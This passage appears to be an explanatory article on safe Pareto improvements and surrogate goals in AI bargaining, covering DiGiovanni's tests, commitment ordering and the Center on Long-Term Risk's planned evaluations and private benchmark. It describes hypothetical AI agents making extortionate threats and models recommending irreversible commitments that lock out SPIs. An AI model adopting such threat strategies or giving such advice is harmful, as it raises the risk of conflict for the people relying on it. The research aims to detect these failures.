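DiGiovanni finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider the condition important. One advantage is that an AI that passes the foreknowledge test won't make conflict more likely when it meets parties that don't use SPIs. The example suggests that passing also removes a reason for B to refuse the SPI early, as the bandits do. If A passes only the participation test and B can publicly rule out the SPI before A sets its demand, A will ask for only 50%, and B will get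 50 instead of at most 40.

Both tests also require the SPI to leave each party's original demand unchanged, which DiGiovanni calls *demand preservation*. He describes all these definitions as provisional. It would be useful to know whether the second test is necessary, because meeting it may require developers to plan their AI systems' bargaining much more deliberately.

### Which commitment comes first

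A surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first knows that future threats will target something it doesn't yet care about, so it has less reason to be cautious than an agent that already cares about the target. DiGiovanni thinks this argument for adopting the goal first is stronger if foreknowledge independence is necessary.

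In the earlier extortion example, suppose B plans to give its agent a surrogate goal later, but first binds it to concede only 10% of the time instead of half. B then expects to lose 1 from each surrogate threat, down from 5. But threats of either kind are now worth −0.8 to A, so A has a reason to resist the arrangement. If A has already bound itself to making default threats, B loses 46 on average from each one, up from 30. If the agent had already had the surrogate goal, it would have had the same reasons to concede as before and might have kept conceding half the time.

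This seems to conflict with the lesson of commitment races, that parties should learn about each other before binding themselves. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. An agent can make a *partial commitment* early, such as handing its future bargaining to a successor with a surrogate goal, and commit to a complete bargaining program later, when it knows more. The surrogate goal determines what the successor will care about but not what it will demand.

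This resolves much of the conflict, but an agent that adopts a surrogate goal early has to choose the goal before it knows who will threaten it or how, so the goal may not be a good substitute for what they would otherwise threaten. Waiting to make the remaining commitments also gives a rival time to commit to a high demand. In DiGiovanni's model, the agent could respond by refusing information about the rival's commitments until it can make its own, which would show the rival that committing early has no influence. He considers this risky because the rival might do the same.

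Delay could also cause incentive lock-out. If SPIs are harder to make attractive when one side commits first, a party that waits too long may lose the chance to use one. DiGiovanni's bargaining model assumes only two agents with no private information, and it leaves out the choices of human developers, who would probably decide when an AI gets a surrogate goal.

### Testing today's models

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models would preserve the option of using SPIs or make the mistakes that worry DiGiovanni. The experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues instead tested whether models could act on a surrogate goal when told or trained to.

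Some of these tests will look at what models do. A model might recommend an irreversible commitment that rules out SPIs, or fail to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable. The Center counts such a recommendation as a possible failure even if the user asked for the commitment. Other tests will look at how models reason:

- whether they can tell what is and isn't an SPI
- whether they reject SPIs because of confused reasoning about other parties' incentives
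- whether they are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute
- whether they look for relevant information before a high-stakes commitment when they have the time and tools to do so

The researchers intend to start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents, and finally to more elaborate simulations. One candidate for these simulations is Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for both conquest and looking after their own populations. They also want to test whether simple measures, such as giving a model reading material about SPIs, improve its behaviour.

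Published progress since April is modest. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, the group has posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely lock out SPIs, but the update doesn't give any results. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how he thinks the work should proceed and what he would count as unambiguously bad behaviour, and invites others to collaborate.

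The Center on Long-Term Risk is also building a benchmark to measure how well models understand and reason about SPIs. It would help researchers decide which parts of their work to hand over to AI. One task might be to find a passage that confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs", and another to repair a faulty theoretical claim. For now, the Center plans to keep the benchmark private rather than offer it to AI companies for training, partly because better conceptual reasoning could also be used for harm. The Center says its very limited capacity is holding back all of this work. Only one of its eight summer fellows was working on SPIs, and it scheduled a four-week online course for August to attract more researchers.

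DiGiovanni warns that attempts to prevent lock-out could have large, harmful side effects. For example, a model trained to be wary of commitments might delay the commitments that SPIs need. This is one reason the Center is looking for narrow, unmistakable errors instead of changing how models bargain in general. It plans to share its findings with safety teams at AI companies, but wants to think more about side effects first.

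He also expects that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and says it's unclear how well evidence from current AIs will apply to future ones. If the researchers learn little from the tests, they will put more effort into theory and preparing to automate their research.

One reader of the agenda asked why tests on current AIs should reveal how future, much more powerful ones will bargain. DiGiovanni replied that AI safety researchers commonly study current systems to prepare for dangerous ones, and that he saw no reason why this would work especially badly for bargaining. One possible reason is that the most dangerous bargaining would depend on abilities that current models lack, such as proving to a rival what they would have done in other circumstances. Tests could still catch current models giving bad advice to the people who are now deciding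 what future systems will be allowed to do.
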